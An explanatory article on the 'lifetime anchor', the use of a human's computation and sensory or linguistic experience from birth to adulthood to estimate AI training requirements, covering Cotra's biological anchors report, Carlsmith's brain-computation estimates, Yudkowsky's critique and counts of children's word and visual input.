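# Human Lifetime Experience as a Yardstick for Forecasting AI Training Requirements

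## What a lifetime anchor is and what it assumes

A lifetime anchor is an estimate of how much computation or data a person needs to grow from a newborn into a competent adult. Forecasters use it as a guide to how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system will need in training. Some versions count computation, meaning all the processing a brain does between birth and adulthood. Others count data, meaning either the words a child hears and reads or everything that comes in through the senses. Neither total is especially large by the standards of modern AI. A person learns to talk, read, drive and hold down a skilled job on roughly three decades of brain activity, so perhaps a machine could learn as much with a similar amount of computation or data.

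The comparison attracts forecasters because they have very little else to go on. When its best-known version appeared in 2020, the human brain was the only working example of a system that could do most of what people do. Nobody had trained an AI system that could, so forecasters had no past project from which to estimate how much computation training one would take.

### The basic terms

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates the brain's total computation from birth to about age 32 at 10^24 FLOP, assuming about 10^15 FLOP per second. Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, so any such figure is a rough translation from one kind of process into another.

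Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which store what they learn in parameters, the numbers that training changes. Writers often compare a parameter with a synapse, a connection between two neurons. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) compares models of about 10^12 parameters with the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses, and suggests from this that human-level intelligence may take 10^15 parameters or more. The suggestion depends on a parameter and a synapse doing comparable work, which nobody has established.

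Language models process text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. The first and longest stage of training is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was pre-trained on 300 billion tokens. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill. Cotra estimates that a person reading without breaks for sleep would need about 100 billion seconds, or about 100 lifetimes of 32 years each, to read what GPT-3 processed.

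Transformative AI, the "TAI" in Cotra's title, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She associates it with world economic growth of around 30% a year, compared with about 3% when she wrote.

### Three uses of the comparison

People use the human lifetime as an estimate, an existence proof and a diagnosis. These uses are easy to confuse, but they require different assumptions.

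Used as an estimate, the comparison implies that training an AI will take about as much computation as a human lifetime. Cotra calls this the lifetime anchor hypothesis. It assumes that researchers' network designs and learning algorithms are about as efficient as human learning, give or take a constant factor. She set the factor at about 1,000 and admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. She based it partly on a rough survey of machines and their natural counterparts, which found that human-made artefacts tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Training a model looks more like manufacturing a machine than running one. She therefore did not expect training to take only the lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP, and her starting median under this hypothesis was about 10^27, with a long tail of higher values.

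Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her report, uses estimates of this kind more loosely, arguing that they put bounds on dates without pinpointing them. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, because by then developers could afford even the enormous training runs that pessimistic assumptions call for. That argument depends on the high end of Cotra's range. The lifetime figure is at the low end and cannot support the same argument, because showing that developers can afford a run of 10^24 FLOP would not persuade anyone who thinks the real requirement is a billion times higher.

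The comparison can serve as an existence proof without predicting how much computation AI training will need. A physical process takes people to adult competence on a lifetime's computation and experience, so some learning method that can do this must exist. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made this argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever takes the fact that people learn quickly, robustly and with little explicit instruction as "a proof that it can be done". He cautioned that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would raise the estimate of a lifetime's computation but leave the proof intact.

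When the comparison is used as a diagnosis, the argument is that AI must lack something because it needs far more training than a child does. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) give a detailed version in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. A toddler with a new toy may poke at it, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or daydream about it, switching between these without help. An AI model learns essentially nothing after its developer releases it, and before that, human engineers choose its data and decide which kind of training comes next. The three researchers conclude that AI lacks the ability to select its own training data, switch between ways of learning and sense how well it is doing.

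The size of the efficiency gap between human learning and AI training depends on what one measures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which predates OpenAI's GPT-6, supposed that GPT-6 would take about 10^29 FLOP to train. If such a model only matched a human, its training would be 100,000 times less efficient than human learning. *More than MACs* (2025) compares energy use instead. A body running at about 100 watts for 25 years uses some 22 megawatt-hours, which the paper equates with the energy needed to train a model of 10 billion parameters, small by current standards. But energy use depends on the hardware's power efficiency as well as the learning method, so a gap in energy is poor evidence that the learning method is at fault. The human figure also covers the whole body, and the brain uses only around a fifth of that energy.

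Anyone who accepts the diagnosis also has a reason to doubt the estimate, at least until someone finds the missing ingredient. The estimate depends on AI training being roughly as efficient as human learning, and the diagnosis starts from the observation that it isn't.

### What the existence proof leaves open

The existence proof applies only to a learner with all the advantages of a human child. The child has a human genome, which natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and a body with eyes and hands. It grows up among parents, teachers and other children who already speak a language and know a great deal.

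Suppose a Spanish speaker becomes fluent in Portuguese in six months. This shows that six months can be enough for someone who already speaks Spanish. It is little evidence of how long a Mandarin speaker would need, and it doesn't show that six months is the shortest time possible.

A machine that starts without the human inheritance may likewise need much more than 10^24 FLOP, because its training has to supply what a baby has at birth. Cotra acknowledges that babies may come with "baked-in priors" about faces, objects and the structure of language. Engineers might find a way to build equivalents into a model, but the experiments needed to find it would also use computation.

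The lifetime figure can't be assumed to be a minimum either. Natural selection favoured brains that kept their owners alive on a limited supply of food, which doesn't guarantee that they learn a trade with the least possible computation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives one specific reason to suspect waste. For a given amount of training computation, there is a best balance between the size of an AI model and the quantity of data. If the same balance applied to brains, a brain as large as ours would ideally learn from about 10,000 times more data than a person ever sees, and a smaller brain with more experience could get further on the same computation. Whether the balance does apply to brains is a guess.

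### From Turing's child machine to Cotra's report

The idea dates back to the early days of AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) considered how to build a machine that could pass for a human in typed conversation. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, and he thought about 10^9 would be enough for the conversation. At the speed he wrote programs, about sixty people would need fifty years to fill that much storage by hand, provided they discarded none of their work.

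Turing proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He attributed the adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He guessed that the initial state was simple, like a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

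That last assumption is a lifetime anchor measured in a teacher's effort instead of FLOP. Turing treated the search for a good child machine separately, so his estimate for education leaves out the effort that search takes. An experimenter would build one machine, see how well it learned, then build another. Turing compared the structure of the machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the search to go faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that fixes it. Dupoux and colleagues describe much the same arrangement in present-day AI, where the evolutionary part consists mostly of scientists trying things and publishing the results.

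Turing also saw that the machine's childhood would differ from a child's. It would have no legs and possibly no eyes, and other children would make fun of it at school. This did not worry him much, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

Seventy years later, Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms and network designs of 2020. She set out six hypotheses and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to describe the minimum requirement. She gave the remaining weight to the possibility that all six were too low.

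| Hypothesis | What sets the estimate | Median training FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | A brain's computation from birth to about age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-scale model; each unit of feedback takes about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-scale model; each unit of feedback takes about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
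| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-scale model; each unit of feedback takes about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | All computation in animal nervous systems since neurons appeared | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra's report gives the short horizon a weight of 20% and the long horizon 15%. A 2022 overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, swaps these two weights.

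The three neural network hypotheses and the genome anchor share a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the amount of data a person would take in during one second. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. K × P^α is the number of such stretches of experience that training requires, which grows with the number of parameters, P. Cotra estimated K and α from existing models, with α at about 0.8. For the neural network hypotheses she centred F on 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, and P on about 3 × 10^14. Her medians for the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) apart, almost entirely because of H.

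The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the formula. They take a total directly from biology and don't specify the model's size or how it learns, so they are simple but hard to check against engineering practice. Cotra saw two ways the lifetime hypothesis could come true, and thought both unlikely. Either a model far smaller than the brain would be enough, learning from feedback that arrives within seconds, or researchers would build a large model that learns some transformative task as efficiently as a human baby could.

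She also objected on economic grounds. Before any correction, the hypothesis assigned a substantial probability to 10^23 FLOP being enough, and DeepMind had already used that much to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. Several companies could have paid for much more, and none had produced anything transformative. Ruling out or discounting the amounts that developers could already afford removed about 30% of the hypothesis's probability and moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

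All of the hypotheses assume that computation is the main obstacle. In an earlier plain-language summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky notes that developers also need researchers, experiments and a way to give a model a huge number of tries at the task that matters. He adds that the last of these could be prohibitively hard. The median date in Cotra's forecast was about 2050, which now looks too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander attributes most of the error to how fast algorithms improved and thinks the anchors held up fairly well.

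The reliability of a lifetime figure depends on what is counted and what is left out. Researchers disagree about how much computing a neuron does, and counting only the words a child encounters gives a far smaller total than counting everything the child sees and hears. The figure may also leave out what a baby inherits and what other people teach it. It is far from obvious that childhood corresponds to pre-training, since so much of what shapes a human learner happened before birth.

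## Counting the computation in a human lifetime

Cotra supposes that a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and that an intelligent person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. The lifetime compute anchor is the product of these two numbers, 10^24 FLOP. At the 2020 price of roughly 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which Scott Alexander quotes in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), that much computation would have cost about $10 million.

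The number of seconds counted matters far less than the estimate of the brain's speed. Ending the count at age 18 lowers the total by a little under half, and leaving out sleep takes off about another third. Cotra notes that starting at conception instead of birth makes no material difference. But even the estimates of the brain's speed that look reasonable differ by a factor of 10,000.

### How fast a brain computes

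The 10^15 figure is based on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He distinguishes this from the question of how many FLOP per second the brain is "equivalent" to, which he thinks is too vague to answer as it stands.

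Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), illustrates this with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge and the only bridge you can study is an old one nearby. If it is made of brick, you can count the bricks and learn that, say, 100,000 are enough, but not whether fewer would do. If it is made of steel, it is unclear what it would mean for some number of bricks to be equivalent to it.

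Cotra's calculation treats 10^15 FLOP per second as the rate at which a brain computes, but Carlsmith's figure estimates a speed sufficient for a computer to do the brain's work. Read strictly, 10^24 FLOP is the computation that would probably be enough to raise an artificial adult if an engineer could give it a childhood and already had the program of a newborn brain (including its rules for learning), which nobody has.

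Carlsmith put most weight on modelling the signals that brain cells send one another. A brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. A neuron signals by firing an electrical spike, which travels along its branches to synapses with other neurons. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second, which is slower than many earlier estimates assumed. Multiplying this rate by the number of synapses gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals at synapses per second. In a simple model, each arrival takes about 1 FLOP to compute. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case synapses do something more complicated, so the full range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

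Computation is also needed to determine whether each neuron fires, given its inputs. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP per second per neuron for this, which across 10^11 neurons again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. The top of that range assumes a level of biological detail that he expects many computational neuroscientists to think unnecessary.

The budget also has to cover learning, the changes experience makes to synapses and neurons. Carlsmith thinks that plausible models of learning fit within the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow, but he calls this a significant source of uncertainty. That uncertainty deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of the lifetime figure, because the lifetime anchor is a claim about how much computation learning takes, not just how much it takes to run a finished mind. Carlsmith's best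 guess is that the brain's other signalling mechanisms, including slower chemical signals and cells other than neurons, add little to the budget, even if some of them are important.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Cotra summarized the argument. A synapse does perhaps one to ten FLOP each time it fires, and it fires about once a second. Since synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, the computation inside neurons would dominate the total only if each neuron used more than a thousand times as many FLOP as a synaptic event. She acknowledged that many people find this too simple and suspect that the brain, being so impressive, must do a lot of computing that nobody has noticed yet.

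Carlsmith uses his other methods as cross-checks. One scales up from a part of the nervous system that computers can roughly imitate, usually the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye that does the first processing of what a person sees. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations per second would reproduce the retina's work, assuming that it detects edges and motion. But the retina also does much more, such as anticipating movement and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict how its output cells fire seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, although Carlsmith is very unsure of that figure. The two estimates for the retina therefore differ by a factor of at least 10,000. Scaling up to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the multiplier ranges from 10^3 to 10^6 depending on whether one goes by weight, neurons, synapses or energy.

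Another check starts from the visual cortex. A good image-recognition network needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second. To scale this up to a whole brain, Carlsmith guessed what share of the visual cortex does a comparable job and how much worse than a person the network is, using values he calls "very made-up". The brain's energy supply, about 20 watts, gives a ceiling. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a unit of information, so an ideal computer on 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP per second. This isn't a strict limit on the brain, which may not work by anything resembling ordinary FLOP. The research group AI Impacts inferred the brain's computing speed by comparing how fast brains and supercomputers move information around.

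Multiplying each estimate by 10^9 seconds gives the corresponding lifetime total:

| Basis of the estimate | Whole brain, FLOP per second | Lifetime total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^22 to 10^26 |
| Retina, Moravec's estimate | 10^12 to 10^15 | 10^21 to 10^24 |
| Retina, neural network models | 10^16 to 10^20 | 10^25 to 10^29 |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^22 to 3 × 10^26 |
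| Energy supply (rough ceiling) | 7 × 10^21 | 7 × 10^30 |
| Movement of information | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and he put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. Over a lifetime of about 10^9 seconds, those rates come to 10^24 and 10^30 FLOP. The range he finds plausible, 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, would have cost between $100,000 and $1 billion in 2020.

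Carlsmith thinks the arguments for a lower estimate of the brain's computation are better than those for a higher one. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Brains also had to fit in a skull, run on little food and grow from a small genome, and evolution could not redesign them from scratch. However, one attempt to imitate a single neuron with a deep neural network could imply about 10^21 FLOP per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

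### From 10^24 to 10^28

Cotra gave four reasons for setting her starting median at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the lifetime total.

AI systems were already using many lifetimes of data. GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. AlphaStar played the video game StarCraft II for 10,000 lifetimes, and OpenAI Five played Dota 2 for 200. None of these systems was close to transformative, and Cotra saw no reason to think a transformative one would need much less data.

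Training on a hundred lifetimes of data can take less than one lifetime of computation. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, a tenth of the lifetime compute anchor, because the model was so small. It used about 10^12 FLOP for each second's worth of reading, a thousandth of Cotra's figure for the brain. A model that used as much computation per second as the brain and needed as much data as these three would take between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP to train. Cotra's 10^27 is in the middle of that range.

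Her next reason was that a larger model does more computation on each piece of data and also needs more data. In the formula she uses for her neural network hypotheses, the data requirement grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. If parameters grow in step with computation per second, training computation grows with the power 1.8, so a model ten times larger takes 10^1.8, or about 63, times as much computation to train. Cotra rounds this to two orders of magnitude. She expected a transformative model to run at about ten times the brain's speed, so this effect alone would account for most of the thousandfold increase.

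Both of these reasons are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that AI training is about as efficient as human learning. If models need hundreds of lifetimes of data, and more as they grow, that is evidence against the hypothesis. Someone who believed that a machine could learn like a child would reply that a bigger brain doesn't need a proportionally longer childhood, so a model ten times larger should need only ten times as much computation to train.

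Comparing human artefacts with their natural counterparts is a more natural way to get a constant factor. Cotra told Filan that eyes have more resolution than cameras and take far less energy to make. Solar panels turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do, but they take much more energy to make. She relied on a brief survey by Paul Christiano, a technical advisor on her report, which estimated that human artefacts take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make. The factor of 1,000 is at the bottom of that range, and using the middle would have put the median at 10^28 before any further correction. It is unclear how much a survey of cameras and solar panels can reveal about learning.

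Cotra's last reason was that babies are born with expectations that a model would have to learn. Part of this might be a fixed amount of extra learning at the start, while the model catches up with a newborn. What babies know at birth is a large subject, and Cotra didn't try to estimate this part.

The spread around this admittedly arbitrary factor of 1,000 is also a matter of judgment. She used a distribution with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, skewed towards higher values. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain covers only four orders of magnitude from end to end, so most of the uncertainty in her final estimate comes from the adjustment rather than from neuroscience.

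Cotra then corrected for what companies had already tried or could have afforded, which raised the median to 10^28 FLOP. She set the probability that a transformative model needs less than AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP, which cost around $1 million, to roughly zero. She made no correction above 10^27 FLOP, which would have cost about $10 billion, and between the two she applied a discount that shrank steadily as the amount of computation rose. The lifetime hypothesis lost about 30% of its probability, compared with about 10% for the short-horizon neural network hypothesis and less than 5% for each of the others.

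She also counted the lost probability against the hypothesis as a whole. This is sound, since a theory deserves less belief once 30% of its probability has been ruled out. Together with the evidence that models need far more examples than people do, this adjustment lowered the weight she gave the hypothesis to 5%.

Cotra calls this an "efficient markets" argument. If a modest sum could buy a transformative model, some company would have bought one. Alexander argues similarly in Astral Codex Ten that if human-level AI took only 10^24 FLOP, developers should have hit it by accident while building a prototype of GPT-4. The argument is strong for amounts that people had actually spent and weaker for amounts they could only have afforded. A company with $100 million to spare in 2020 still had to know what kind of model to train and on what data. Perhaps nobody had trained a transformative model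 because the amount of computation was too small, or because nobody had yet worked out how to use it. Cotra's fading discount reflects this, but she chose how fast it fades, and she describes the procedure as a loose approximation.

The phrase "lifetime anchor" can refer to two numbers that differ by a factor of 10,000. One is an estimate of the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32. The other is a forecast that adjusts this estimate using Cotra's judgments about how much more computation engineers would need to produce a mind than a childhood does. People who quote the first number, 10^24, as the computation an AI needs leave out this adjustment, which can't be derived from neuroscience.

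### The objection that brains and machines spend computation differently

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on making advanced AI safe, thinks the whole exercise is worthless. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues this through imaginary conversations with forecasters from different decades, the last of whom speaks for Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky doesn't much care whether the brain performs 10^13 or 10^15 FLOP per second.

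Yudkowsky starts with Moravec, who in his 1988 book *Mind Children* extrapolated from the retina to estimate that the whole brain performs 10^13 operations per second. Moravec projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and expected human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed on schedule, but human-level AI had not arrived. In 2001, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil calculated that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023, assuming the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second. A few years later, someone on the internet added up the computation in all of evolution and got about 10^43 operations. Each forecaster could say that earlier ones had measured the wrong biological quantity. Yudkowsky sees Cotra's report as the next forecast in this series.

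Yudkowsky's central argument is an analogy with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would infer that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. Brains and chips use energy so differently that matching the totals is uninformative. Yudkowsky says they will use computation just as differently, and that comparing computation only looks better because people know less about how either one turns it into thought.

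He also says that a forecast of the date would need to account for how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph but not the other two. Biology supplies a single data point, and it comes from natural selection, which works very differently from engineering.

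The lifetime figure could be too high or too low, depending on how well researchers understand intelligence. Yudkowsky is confident that someone who really understood it could build a human-level mind with less computation than a brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of operations in parallel. A fast serial computer can imitate a parallel one step by step, but a slow parallel machine can't generally imitate a fast serial one. Researchers who understand less may need far more computation than a brain uses, or may fail with any amount.

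Near the end, Yudkowsky concedes that anyone who insists on using biology should at least use two bad anchors instead of one. The first is the computation needed to evolve a mind by blind search, and the second is the computation needed to run a single brain. As researchers learn more, the computation they need moves from the first towards the second. Alexander takes the lower end to be a human childhood, which would make it the lifetime compute anchor. On that reading, 10^24 FLOP marks the direction in which better methods push the requirement, but it is not a forecast. Yudkowsky still thinks using two anchors is a mistake, though a slightly less harmful one than using a single anchor.

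### Which replies work

Cotra doesn't seem to have answered Yudkowsky directly, but months before his essay appeared she had explained to Filan why she thought the older forecasts came too early. She said that Kurzweil and others had estimated the cost of a computer that could run a brain, but underestimated the cost of finding the program to run on it. Moravec's forecast supports her explanation. A computer that performs 10^13 operations per second, his estimate of the brain's speed, needs 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to perform one lifetime of brain computation. Even if training an AI took exactly that much computation, a machine that reached that speed in 2010 wouldn't have finished until 2042. The failure of his forecast is therefore good evidence against predicting AI from when hardware matches the brain's speed, but almost no evidence about predictions based on the total computation in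 a lifetime.

Yudkowsky replies that the omission wasn't obvious at the time. In 1988 AI mostly meant programs that people wrote and ran, and nobody could know that the field would come to use millions of times more computation to train a system than to run it. He argues that Cotra may have left out something equally large that will look just as obvious later. That is a fair objection, but it justifies wide error bars more than it justifies discarding the estimate.

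Moravec's estimate also creates a problem for the lifetime anchor. If the brain performs only 10^13 operations per second, a lifetime comes to 10^22 operations, and AlphaStar had used ten times that by 2019. Either the brain is faster than Moravec thought, or AI training in 2019 was much less efficient than childhood learning. AlphaStar learned only one game, so this isn't a clean test, but it shows that the lower part of Carlsmith's range was already in doubt before Cotra published.

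Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still values it for the bounds it sets, which come from the high anchors. His point in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Moravec did rather well matters more for the lifetime figure. Moravec was trying to predict, decades ahead, the arrival of a technology that nobody had a plan to build and most people thought too remote to consider. Karnofsky's own median when he replied was around 2060, and he judged that a forecast of 2010 to 2020 made in 1988 looked impressive by that standard. It should look even better to Yudkowsky, who expected AI sooner than Karnofsky did.

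A poor estimate of the brain's computation can still give a passable date, partly because computing grows so fast. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec remarks that an error of three orders of magnitude shifts the forecast by only ten years of Moore's law, the long-running trend of cheaper and faster chips. Recent growth has been faster than that. In his 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cites Epoch AI's estimate that the computation in the largest training runs grows about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, it takes only about seven years to cross Carlsmith's whole plausible range, from 10^22 to 10^26. A passable date is therefore not good evidence that the biological estimate was accurate.

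Karnofsky also responds to the comparison with the brain's 20 watts. He says he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI performance rose steadily with power use, if AI systems had started to do insect-like things at around insect-like power levels, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation comes close to meeting those conditions and power doesn't. He also sees more reason to expect scientists to roughly match the brain's efficiency in using computation than its efficiency in using energy.

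This explains why computation is a better thing to count than watts, but it doesn't show that the brain's total is the right one. Performance can rise steadily with computation and still reach the human level at 10^22 FLOP, 10^30 FLOP, or some other total. Connecting the two scales would require comparing machines with animals at several sizes, and the existing comparisons are very rough. Cotra's report includes the suggestion that DeepMind's StarCraft system does about as much computing as a honeybee and seems about as impressive. Alexander reasonably questions this because it's unclear what the system is supposed to be impressive at.

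One reader who commented on Karnofsky's reply argued that evolution and human research are both searches for ways to build a mind, but they take different routes, so anyone who uses the computation one required to predict what the other will require has to show that the two are related. Another commenter replied that they plainly are, because researchers know about brains and have borrowed from them, and deep learning is partly an attempt to copy how brains work. That gives some reason to expect the two totals to be similar, but it doesn't establish how similar, and under a distribution as wide as Cotra's they could be very far apart.

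Alexander is the most sympathetic to Yudkowsky of those who replied. He imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space, measures it, and predicts that humans will have spaceships once their ships are as big as the Moon. With a little fudging, the trend in ship sizes gives 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. The scientist's mistake is to think that progress depends on whatever is easiest to measure. Alexander answers on Cotra's behalf that computation, unlike the length of a ship, can substitute for understanding. A researcher with no idea how to play Go could in principle search every possible game, and learning more about Go reduces the computation the search needs.

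Chess shows how far computation can substitute for knowledge. Christiano estimated that modern algorithms would have cut the computation needed to win the 1995 world computer chess championship about 50-fold, while modern hardware would have cut its cost well over a thousandfold. But algorithms matter more than hardware if the target is the standard of play in 2015, because the old programs can't make good use of so much computation. The point at which more computation stops making up for missing knowledge depends on the algorithm, and counting synapses doesn't help locate it.

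Some of Yudkowsky's predictions have not held up. He suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stop producing gains at about the level of GPT-4, and AI models are now far beyond that. He also expected researchers to find a fundamentally different route, but Alexander wrote in 2026 that no such shift had occurred. Progress has looked much more like a steady multiplication of computation than Yudkowsky expected, which makes computation a reasonable basis for forecasts.

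His complaint about the lifetime figure has held up better. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls as researchers learn, at a rate that can't be inferred from biology. Alexander reports that it fell about threefold a year from 2020 to 2025. At that pace, it falls by a factor of 1,000 in a little over six years, about the time between GPT-3 and the models of 2026. That factor equals Cotra's entire adjustment from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, which she had to choose more or less arbitrarily.

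## Counting the data in a human childhood

The computation in a human lifetime is uncertain because nobody knows how much a neuron computes. The lifetime data anchor depends almost entirely on which kinds of experience it includes. Researchers can count the words a toddler hears by putting a recorder in the child's pocket, but the child also sees, touches things and moves about. Estimates of the data a four-year-old has had range from as much as the largest language models to about a millionth as much.

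### Words heard and read

Words are the obvious unit for a comparison with language models, which learn mostly from text. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) extrapolates rough bounds from samples of the speech around children. A child surrounded by talk hears at most about 10^6 words a month, or 6 × 10^7 by age five and about 2 × 10^8 by age 20. Reading two or three books a week adds some 10^7 words a year, so a 20-year-old who reads a lot might reach 4 × 10^8. Children in homes with little talk hear about 10^5 words a month, or 6 × 10^6 by age five.

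Frank compared these totals with the training data for GPT-3, which he puts at 5 × 10^11 tokens, and Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, at 10^12. The gap is about five orders of magnitude for the children who hear least and at least three for the most literate adults. It has since grown because developers now use far more text. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, lists recent open models with training sets of 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens. Forty trillion tokens is about 3 × 10^13 words, or 500,000 times as many as a five-year-old at the top of Frank's range has heard. Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever, gets a similar result in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood.

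Some children hear a good deal more speech than others. Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 American families for an hour a month. In *Meaningful Differences in the Everyday Experience of Young American Children* (1995), they estimated that by age four a child of professional parents had heard about 45 million words and a child of parents on welfare about 13 million. The size of that difference is doubtful, because only six of the families were on welfare and the totals are extrapolated far beyond the recordings. Jill Gilkerson and colleagues later made day-long recordings of children up to age four. Their 2017 results, cited in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, come to a few million adult words a year, which is between Frank's two bounds.

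The count also depends on whether one includes all the speech within a child's earshot or only speech directed to the child. Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson recorded ten small children in a Mayan village in southern Mexico for *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village* (2020). Adults seldom spoke to the children directly, but the children still seemed to babble, say their first words and combine words at about the usual ages. Counting only directed speech would further widen the gap between the amount of language children hear and the amount language models train on.

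Even allowing for this variation, language models are trained on far more words than any child encounters. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on Wellesley College's computer science site, includes a deliberately absurd case in which a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. The total by age four is 105 million words, only about twice Frank's upper bound for that age.

Part of the apparent difference in sample efficiency may still come from the tests. Frank points out that researchers usually give language models hard reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of guidance. He expects a gap to remain under fairer testing, since adults can pass most of the tests given to language models after encountering only a tiny fraction of the text the models were trained on. One possible explanation he offers is that children learn what words mean by seeing, touching and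 tasting the things the words refer to. If so, that is a reason to count sensory input as data too.

### Bytes through the eyes

The best-known attempt to count the data in a childhood comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks whose company builds AI to learn from video and other records of the physical world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10^7 seconds. The two optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second from the eyes to the brain, for a total of roughly 10^14 bytes. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about the same amount and says a person would need some 400,000 years to read it.

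An earlier version of this comparison put the child about 50 times ahead. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun said in 2024 that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second, which gives 10^15 bytes by age four. He put the training corpus at 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) calculates the optic nerve rate from a million nerve fibres per eye, two eyes, and 10 bytes per second per fibre. LeCun has since cut the nerve rate tenfold and made the corpus five times larger, which removes the child's lead.

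The lower rate fits the measurements better. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Koch and colleagues measured how much information the output cells of a guinea pig's retina transmit. Live Science reported that about 100,000 of these cells sent roughly 875,000 bits per second. A human retina has about ten times as many output cells, which suggests roughly 10 million bits per second per eye, or about 2.5 megabytes per second for both eyes, if human cells behave like a guinea pig's. That is a little under 10 bits per second per fibre, whereas LeCun had assumed 10 bytes.

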